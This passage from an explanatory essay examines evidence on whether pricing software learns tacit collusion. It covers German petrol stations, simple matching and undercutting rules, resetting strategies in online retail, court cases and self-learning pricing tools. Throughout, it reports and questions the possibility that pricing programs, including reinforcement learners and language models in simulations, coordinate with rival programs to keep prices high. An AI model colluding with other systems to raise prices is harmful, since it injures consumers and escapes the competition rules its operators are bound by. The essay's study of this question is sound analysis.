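### Did the stations' software learn to collude?

Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. The stations also became more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Assad and colleagues infer that the programs learned tacit collusion, since a station gains little from undercutting a rival that will immediately match its price.

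The delay fits learning in general better than it fits the kind of learning in the simulations. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes in a year, fewer than the number of entries in one program's table in the 2020 study. If the software learned to collude at all, it must have learned much more efficiently than the simulated programs or trained on other data. Managers may also have needed a year to see how their rivals' software reacted and adjust their own settings.

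The researchers observed neither the software nor its learning rule. Clark and Ershov say that many such products will use reinforcement learning, but they base their description on the suppliers' promotional material. Werner describes petrol-pricing programs that use neural networks and rely on existing data sets instead of learning from their own interaction with the market. If the stations used such programs, the study is not about the kind of reinforcement learner used in the simulations.

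The two stations may also have used the same supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. A common supplier could make rivals' prices move together through shared data or a shared pricing rule, without either program learning to punish price cuts. Clark and Ershov say they don't know whether competing stations used the same algorithm, and recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software. The petrol data are therefore good evidence that margins rise when all nearby competitors automate their pricing, but weak evidence about the cause.

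### High prices from simple rules

Programs can raise prices without learning. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, document that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In their model, even simple rules of this kind can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium.

Suppose seller A sets its price once a day, and seller B's software matches that price within minutes. A can win few customers from B by cutting its price, because B's price falls too before many customers have bought. Under the demand function from the 2020 study, A's most profitable choice is therefore the monopoly price of 1.925, which B's software then matches.

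Even a rule that always undercuts can have the same effect. If B's software charges 0.10 less than A, A does best by charging about 1.97, and B then charges 1.87. A earns 0.29 and B earns 0.38, compared with 0.22 each under competition. If A cut its price to win back customers, B would stay 0.10 cheaper, so the cut would mostly reduce A's margin.

B's automatic response deters price cuts, much as punishment does in tacit collusion. But A doesn't need to be patient, because B responds before A has made much extra profit. B's program also doesn't need to learn anything. So high prices together with quick reactions to price cuts are poor evidence that a program has taught itself to collude. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices in this way, and that regulators who look only for collusion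 will miss the harm.

This mechanism doesn't fit the petrol data well. It implies some increase when only one station adopts, but Assad and colleagues found none. Also, at stations with a break in average response time, that time fell by only ten minutes, a small advantage over a rival.

If both sellers use software that undercuts, they drive each other's prices down. Evidence from online retail suggests that this happens at first. In Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, firms that started using automatic repricing tools cut their prices by 17 percent, and market prices fell by 10 percent. Suppliers of these tools have responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price so that competitors will follow. Musolff finds these strategies effective.

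The resulting pattern resembles the price cycles in Klein's simulations with 25 prices, but it has a different origin. Klein's programs learned the pattern by trial and error, whereas the suppliers designed their resetting strategies to escape price wars.

The effect also depends on how many sellers in a market use software. *Algorithms in the Marketplace* studies automated pricing on Bol.com, a Dutch online retailer. Werner cites the data as showing that outcomes vary with the exact number of algorithms, as they did in the experiments that mixed programs and people.

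### Shared software and the law

Most legal cases about pricing software do not concern spontaneous collusion. In the United States, an Amazon poster seller pleaded guilty to using code to carry out a price-fixing agreement. By late 2025, US courts had allowed claims against landlords who gave private data to a shared pricing service, while trial courts had dismissed similar claims against hotels. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that if programs arrive at high prices without any agreement or communication between firms, adopting them independently would not break competition law in most countries.

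### Learning programs already in use

Some firms use reinforcement learning to set prices. Werner cites two examples from China. Researchers at the retailer Alibaba reported in 2019 that a form of Q-learning had outperformed their earlier pricing methods, and a leading budget hotel group uses reinforcement learning to set discounts. In a survey of third-party pricing tools for sellers on platforms such as Amazon, Calzolari and Hanspach found that 27 percent were advertised as self-learning, while 44 percent used less sophisticated methods such as fixed rules.

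These reports make the simulations more relevant, but they don't show what happens when two such programs compete. A supplier's claim that its product is self-learning also doesn't establish whether the product experiments with live prices, trains on past sales or uses rivals' prices at all. To test for learned collusion in a real market, researchers would need to know which programs competitors use, how those programs learn, and what the competitors charged before and after adopting them. The petrol study has the prices but lacks information about the programs. None of the field studies above identifies competing sellers that use language models to set prices, so the evidence on those models still comes from simulated markets.
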